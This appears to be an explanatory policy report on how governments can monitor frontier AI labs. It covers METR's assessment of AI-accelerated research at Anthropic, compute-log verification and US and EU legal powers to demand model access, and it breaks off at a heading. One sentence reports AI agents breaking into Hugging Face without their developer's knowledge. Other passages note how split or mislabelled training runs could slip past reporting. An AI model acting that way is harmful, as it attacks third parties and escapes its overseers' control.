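From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR conducted a narrower study of Anthropic. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

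Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. The access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. The spring pilot went further in that respect.

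Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Well-specified tasks have results that a program or another model can grade, so the finding may not apply to less clearly defined work.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's older scores understated its progress, which would make the recent gains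 look larger.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

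The study also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

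The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models. An official who had read only the public report in August would have had a more reassuring picture than the company had.

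In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's published February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted evidence. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

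The missing evidence concerns the conclusions that matter most to a government. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not see the full version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Readers can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to take METR's word on why it is happening and whether it will continue.

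Outsiders can infer a little. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, researchers' output has to rise to four to nine times its previous level, the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements are found first.

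Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal polls, but they voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The difference between "more than two" and "about ten" would matter a lot to someone planning for an emergency.

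Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. That is a good reason not to publish them, especially given concerns about an AI race, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government that can keep them confidential. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the unredacted version.

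### Does any government have the same view?

A government apparently cannot see what happens inside the company, although part of the record is secret. METR is a private body funded by donations and has no official powers. It belongs to a consortium run by NIST, works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. There is no sign that any of these government bodies received the unredacted assessment, and METR's confidentiality promises presumably prevent it from sharing the evidence without Anthropic's permission.

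The agreements described so far don't clearly provide for this kind of access. NIST's announcements mention neither headcount nor training measurements, Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind doesn't mention internal use, and the American state laws require only summaries. Anthropic may also brief officials privately.

Even CAISI could afford this work, since two and a half people for eleven weeks is roughly half a year of one person's time. Finding the right people would be harder, because METR's staff had years of experience with these companies' models and knew which figures to ask for. Employees might also speak less freely to an official than to a nonprofit, especially if the official's colleagues could restrict the company's products.

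In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading labs and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. If those evaluators are private, a government would still need an agreement on what they can share with it and how quickly.

### What compute logs can show

A government could also monitor a company's computers. Compute logs record which computing jobs ran on which chips. Companies already keep them to share chips between teams and find faults. A typical entry lists the account that started the job, the number and type of chips, and the start and finish times. Other systems measure how busy the chips were and how much power they drew.

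Officials can learn a fair amount from how a company uses its chips. A single job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks is almost certainly training a large model, while work for customers rises and falls with the time of day. If a very large job ended in March and no new product had appeared by June, officials would have good reason to ask what the company was doing with the result. If the logs separate jobs started by employees from jobs started by AI agents, officials can also see how much of the research AI is running.

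The size of a training run is simple to calculate. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed.

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

On day 58, the run would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a model.

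Now suppose the developer splits the work evenly between two data centres, and each site files its own report. Each report would show about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A rule that counts all the computing behind one model would still catch the run, as long as the developer adds up the figures honestly. Neither site's operator could catch it alone, because each sees only half the work. The total also depends on utilisation. At 25 percent instead of 40, the whole run comes to 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just short of the threshold, so an inspector who knows only the number of chips and days can't tell whether the run reached it.

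Logs show little about what a model can do. Two training runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability because one team has better methods or data. In METR's work at Anthropic, faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so an official who tracked only the size of training runs would probably have missed it. Logs also don't show whether an agent had permission to start a job, unless somebody compares them with the company's access rules. A company could also label its jobs falsely to mislead inspectors.

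### The American reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came close to collecting some of this information routinely. In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or had very large computing clusters. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial capacity for national defence. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun demanding the reports.

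To make the reporting regular, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. They would also have had to report clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second and were connected at 300 gigabits a second or faster.

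The government would have learned of the project in the example only through the test for models. The developer's 50,000 chips can together perform at most 5 × 10^19 operations a second, which is half the threshold for the cluster test.

Notifications would have had to cover the company's plans for the next six months as well as its current work. This was the most valuable part of the proposal, because officials would have heard about a large training run before it started, whether or not the company meant to sell the model. The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024) lists their main subjects as development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous abilities.

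But the rule's thresholds concerned training and hardware, so they would not have required a company to report that it had let an existing model approve code or run experiments unsupervised. Officials might have found out if they had thought to ask a follow-up question.

The public could comment on the proposal until 11 October 2024, according to FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, the proposal's two main legal foundations were that order and the Defense Production Act, which did not depend on the order. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. Under the review that Trump created in 2026, developers choose whether to tell the government about a model still in training.

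### Cloud records and technical checks

Developers that rent their computing power leave a second set of records with the cloud provider. The provider knows who paid, how many chips they used and when. Because the developer can't easily alter these records, officials could use them to check the developer's own logs. This works less well for a company that owns its data centres, as Google does. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, for example, so a rule that made Google study Anthropic's training runs more closely would give it useful information about a rival.

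The loss of privacy depends on how much the provider has to look at. Hospitals, banks and law firms use the same cloud services as AI developers. If providers reported only extremely large jobs, and gave only the customer, the number of chips and the dates, nearly all other customers would be unaffected. But a developer could split its work between several accounts or providers, as in the two-site example. Lowering the size threshold for reporting would catch more of these cases, but it would also expose more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Inspecting the data in the jobs would be far more intrusive, since training data can include private conversations and medical records.

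Technical verification means checking a company's claims against physical or mathematical evidence. The simplest method is to compare totals. Inspectors can add up the hours of chip use in the logs and see whether they match the number of chips the company bought and the electricity it used. A site with 50,000 busy chips draws tens of megawatts, so it would be hard for the company to claim the site was idle. Inspectors can compare totals without reading the company's data, but they can't distinguish training from other heavy use this way.

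A more ambitious check would repeat part of a training run. The company would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would reveal any later change. The inspectors would choose one interval at random, and the company would repeat that stretch of training on a computer that both sides trust. If the result closely matches the next saved copy, the company's account of that stretch is probably true. Small numerical differences between runs make an exact match unlikely, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how much difference to allow.

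The trusted computer would need the model's weights and a sample of its training data, so a breach there could be as damaging as a breach at the company. Repeating declared runs also can't uncover undeclared ones, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips. None of the published American or British agreements provides for either check.

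## What legal powers does the US government have to demand access?

No federal statute gives officials a general right to examine an AI model before its release. If a developer refuses access, officials must use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as arms production, exports and criminal investigations. Some of these laws let the government obtain information, and others let it stop a company from distributing a product. In June 2026 the government needed only hours to block two of Anthropic's models, but it would probably need weeks to examine an uncooperative developer's model.

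The speeds in this table are rough estimates, apart from the one for export controls.

| Power | Can it obtain a model or records? | Can it block distribution? | Speed | Chances in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agreement with NIST | Whatever the company agrees to | No | Up to the company | Probably little for a court to enforce |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Records, yes; a working model, perhaps | No | Days to demand, weeks to enforce | Good for records, uncertain for models |
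| Defense Production Act, Title I | Perhaps, as a service the company has to sell | Only after special findings | Days to weeks | Untested for AI |
| Regulator's subpoena | Records | No | Weeks | Good within the regulator's remit |
| Search warrant | Evidence of a crime, possibly including weights | Not directly | Hours to days | Good with probable cause |
| Procurement conditions | Whatever the contract specifies | Only in the government's own supply chain | Months | Good for purchases, poor for wider bans |
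| Export controls | Records, and more as a condition of a licence | Yes, for foreign users | Hours | Strained legal reading, but weak judicial review |
| Emergency economic powers | Records of foreign transactions | Yes, for foreign users | Days | Weaker than export controls |

### Why NIST can only ask

NIST's basic statute (15 U.S.C. 272) authorises it to help industry develop technology and to enter contracts, including cooperative research arrangements. A later law directed it to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. Neither law lets NIST subpoena a developer, enter its offices or fine it for refusing a test, so NIST can get access under them only if the developer agrees.

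Whether the memoranda are enforceable depends on their texts, which nobody outside the parties has read. An American court would ask whether both sides meant to be bound, whether each gave something of value, and whether the official who signed had authority to commit the government. A memorandum that only describes intentions usually fails the first test. A clause that makes a definite promise might pass, though, because a document's title doesn't decide whether it is binding.

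Even a binding promise of access might not help the government much. The usual remedy for breaking one is money, and the damages for a test that never took place are hard to calculate. A judge could order the company to provide the access it promised, but judges are reluctant to supervise months of technical cooperation.

### Demanding records under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry in the interest of national defence. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) comes closest to a general power to obtain information from an AI developer. Under it, the president, or an agency acting for the president, can demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on this act.

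Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a strong basis for demanding records such as test results, incident reports, chip counts and lists of internal models. The demand has to serve the administration of the act, but the act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 would therefore easily cover questions about a model's hacking ability, but not a broad inquiry into whether chatbots flatter their users.

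The law is much less clear about access to the model itself. Officials could argue that weights on a server are "property" and that testing them is a form of inspection. The company could reply that inspection doesn't include running the model for two weeks on its chips, let alone making its engineers remove the safeguards first. No court seems to have decided the question.

The power also takes time to use. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. If the company ignores a subpoena, the government must ask a federal court to enforce it. The maximum fine is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, although the section also provides for up to a year in prison. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the maximum fine to $100,000.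 Information obtained under this power usually stays confidential.

### Priority orders and the threat of February 2026

Title I of the act lets the government require a company to accept a contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. An agency could try to order a testing service, such as three weeks' use of a new model with its safeguards removed.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject such an order, with shorter deadlines in emergencies. It may reject an order for a service it doesn't perform. A developer could argue that it sells access only to finished products, not to the version without safeguards. But developers frequently supply CAISI with that version, and this past cooperation might weaken their case for refusing, because the government could answer that they already perform the service.

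According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute's wording applies this condition to controlling the general distribution of a material, so a single testing contract might not need the finding, but an order specifying who may use a developer's model almost certainly would.

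Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to testing Title I in February 2026. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by the end of the week. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the legality of using the act depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that nobody had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe.

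A request to test a model is a smaller demand than removing limits on its military use, so the government would have a better case for access than Hegseth had for his demand. But the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday, according to the legal publication Lawfare, and no judge ruled on it.

### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, but it let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

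The Defense Production Act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, as printed in the Congressional Record, is a spending bill that includes extensions for expiring programmes. It became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) listed the Defense Production Act among those extensions. The extensions in neighbouring sections of the draft lasted until 11 December 2026, so the Defense Production Act probably expires then too unless Congress acts again.

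During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably place priority orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, and Section 705, which covers demands for information, is not among them. But the section's wording extends the power for two years after the act stops being in effect, so officials could argue that they can still demand records during a lapse.

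Congress may also narrow Title I. The modernization bill would restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by August. If the House bill becomes law, officials would need the president to declare an emergency before they could order a pre-release test.

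### Subpoenas and warrants

Several agencies can demand documents without a judge's approval, but each is limited to its own subject. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect them of anything. It used this power in January 2024 to question Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors and partners about their business deals, and gave them 45 days to answer. In September 2025 it asked seven companies how they test chatbots for harm to children. It could probably ask similar questions about a dangerous model, but it would get documents rather than the model. The 45 days it allowed in 2024 is also longer than the whole review that Trump created in June 2026.

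Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and could use one to obtain the unredacted METR report on Anthropic, for example. A subpoena wouldn't directly help an agency that wants to test a model immediately.

A search warrant is faster, because a judge can sign one the same day investigators apply for it. Investigators need probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime, but the company they search doesn't have to be a suspect. If somebody used an unreleased model to break into a bank's computers, a warrant could cover the developer's logs and perhaps a copy of the model's weights.

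However, building a dangerous model is not in itself a crime. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the problem. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime when a person does it intentionally, but it is less clear whether anyone commits that crime when AI agents do it without their developer's knowledge. A warrant also limits investigators to the evidence it describes, so they couldn't use one to conduct general safety testing.

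### The right to a review before complying

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused risked arrest, up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. By five votes to four, the court struck the ordinance down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply.

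The court did not require a warrant for every inspection. An officer could issue a subpoena, and an owner who objected could ask a judge to cancel it before handing anything over. If the officer feared the owner would alter the register, police could guard it until the judge decided.

A Section 705 demand for AI records probably complies with *Patel* when officials use a subpoena, since the company can object in court before it produces anything. An inspector who arrived unannounced and threatened to prosecute staff for refusing on the spot would deny the company that chance, as the Los Angeles police did to hotels. If the government expects to need answers quickly, it could arrange in advance for a judge to be available at night.

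There are three main ways around this review:

- **Consent.** An access agreement is written evidence that the company has consented to a particular kind of test, which makes it useful to the government even if no court would enforce it. But a company can usually withdraw its consent.
- **An emergency.** Officers can act without a warrant when waiting would risk lives or the destruction of evidence. This might apply if attackers were copying a model's weights at that moment. It would be hard to justify after an alarming test result on a model that the company had already shut down.
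- **A closely regulated industry.** Businesses with a long history of heavy regulation can expect inspections without a warrant. The court in *Patel* counted only four that it had recognised: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, despite the many rules they follow. Frontier AI, with a few recent state laws, is a much weaker candidate.

Congress could create an inspection scheme with its own procedure, but until it does, a developer has a good chance of delaying a surprise inspection. The developer might also claim that forced disclosure of trade secrets takes its property without compensation. It can't refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination, because corporations don't have that right.

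### Conditions on government purchases

When the government buys AI models, it can require access as a term of the contract. For example, it could insist on testing every new version before using it, or on inspecting incident reports. Courts would probably uphold these terms, because no company has to sell to the government and the conditions relate to what the government is buying. However, the terms take months to negotiate, and they give the government no access to companies that don't want its business.

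The dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of the government's power as a buyer. Hegseth had directed that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The law firm Jones Walker identified 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement statute, as the legal basis for the designation.

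The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department’s designation of Anthropic*. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the administrative record justifying the government's actions "slim". In another case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government therefore seems to have a fairly strong right to choose its own suppliers, but a much weaker right to damage a company's private business for rejecting the government's terms.

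### The export-control letter of June 2026

The government got its fastest result from export controls. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

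The letter also threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Few companies would risk these penalties to test whether such a letter was lawful.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to semiconductor companies, usually about particular customers in China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth. Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither fits a worldwide ban well.

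The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear some factual basis. But the letter also covered people from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. The government's best reply is that a ban limited to a few countries could be evaded, because a spy in Beijing can open an account under a Canadian name.

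The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It helps the government by expressly allowing interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required. However, it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process that must include a period for public comment. There is no sign that the department had put either model through that process.

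Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the required notice process and, if not, what entitled it to bypass that process. They also requested the evidence of a military intelligence risk and asked whether rival models with similar abilities had gone through the same evaluation. Other questions were whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, what would get the ban lifted, and who would decide.

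The department doesn't appear to have published a reply, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its Bureau of Industry and Security, answered some similar questions at a House hearing in July. He said that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That answer is about licensing and doesn't explain how the models became an identified technology under the statute.

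Kessler also said that the department's risk assessments come from CAISI, which is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision. If Kessler was right, the results of a voluntary test could support an order against the developer that agreed to it.

### Is a model controlled technology?

Export law controls commodities, software and technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter didn't identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required to develop, produce or use. The word "models" in the definition dates from 1996 or earlier and has nothing to do with AI.

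In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might try to control:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so the control would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them. Some of those employees might be the people needed to fix the safeguards.
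- **Dangerous outputs.** Working instructions for a cyberattack could count as information needed to use some controlled item. This would support a control on those answers, and on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them.
- **All use of the model.** This is what the letter covered, and it has the weakest support in existing law.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the argument about outputs. The letter named the models but not particular outputs or the controlled items they might help to make. Outputs that nobody has requested don't exist yet, so controlling them in advance comes close to controlling "potential access", which the bureau has previously said is not enough.

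The government could have used its control list, which assigns numbered categories to items. The Biden administration added model weights to that list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could still publish a temporary category with technical thresholds. That would be slower than a letter, but every developer would know which models the rule covers.

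### Is remote use an export?

Even if a model counts as controlled technology, the government has to show that using it over the internet is an export. Exports include sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national. A foreign engineer who opens a file of model weights in San Francisco probably receives a deemed export, but a foreign customer who queries the model over the internet never sees its weights, source code or design.

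The bureau's past statements mostly favour the customer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau also said in a 2016 rule that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release.

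The government's strongest counterargument rests on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, giving someone access starts to resemble transferring the technology.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. With much effort, a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program and it copies the ability that worries the government.

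In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from unenacted bills, because members may vote for one just to remove doubt about a power that already exists. If the Senate also passes the bill, the government would win most of the argument about remote use, though it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

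### Legion LegalTech and the question no judge answered

Anthropic didn't sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web reported. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected in sanctions law.

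Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on the dispute, so the department can make the same claim again.

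Legion might have lost even with the better reading of the law. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's export decisions from that review. A challenger can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, but the second argument is very hard to win.

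Export restrictions under the Export Control Reform Act are hard to challenge in court. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the act didn't allow restrictions over human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington left the restrictions in place. Judge Katsas wrote for the court that the company had to show a violation of clear and mandatory limits, so an ordinary mistake in interpreting the act would not have been enough.

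Under that standard, a challenger's best argument may be the lack of public comment, which the statute explicitly requires. Although most of the commentary favours the argument about remote use, it is probably weaker because the act's definition of "export" uses the word "includes", which leaves some room for new readings. The department could also defend part of the order under the military intelligence rule alone. A court might then uphold the ban for users in China and Russia and strike it down for everyone else.

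### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest and demand full records of them. The Treasury Department already uses the act to restrict some cloud services for Russia, so the government can apply it to remote access more easily than it can apply export law.

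The act is mostly useless for examining a model, though. Officials could demand records of a Chinese customer's dealings with an American developer, but a model used only by the developer's American staff involves no foreign transaction.

Unlike export law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a limit, the Berman Amendment, that protects the exchange of informational materials with foreigners. An AI model's written answers arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review concludes that using the act would be "even shakier" than the route Lutnick chose. The existing emergency order on information technology doesn't fit well either, because it concerns risky imports.

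### Using a block to get access

Officials can also obtain access indirectly by using a power to block distribution. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department demand records from people subject to the Act and attach conditions to licences. In principle, the department could license a model for foreign users only if the developer first submitted it for testing.

The government didn't need a formal condition in June to secure a commitment to access. According to Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, Anthropic's commitments around the withdrawal of the controls included access for government testers before future releases. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The letter included no criteria for that decision and no promise of a hearing.

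At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June executive order. The order's clause against licensing doesn't prevent the bureau from using these tools, because they come from a different law.

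The threat works best against a company with a product to sell abroad, and less well against a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own research. An order could bar that developer's foreign employees from using the model. This would hurt the developer, because American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. But the remaining staff could keep working, and the government still would not have gained access to the model.

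## What do laws that require access or disclosure look like?

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from a developer, order it to provide access to a model, and fine it for refusing. American officials have no similar law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require developers to write reports.

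### The EU procedure, step by step

The AI Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm through, for example, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces both sets of rules.

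1. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards. It can also skip this step.
2. The Commission sends a request for information. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, it can ask for the documentation that the act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
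3. The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds. Either the information from step 2 was insufficient to judge compliance, or the office is investigating a systemic risk.
4. The Commission requests access to the model, through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
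5. If the results are bad enough, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The second ground for an evaluation, a suspected systemic risk, doesn't depend on the first. It matters most in an emergency because the AI Office can evaluate the model without waiting for documents. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an evaluation with a formal alert, which needs only a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

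Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company risks a fine if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, compared with $10,000 under America's Defense Production Act.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. But in urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do this, it needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the act.

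### How deep the access can go

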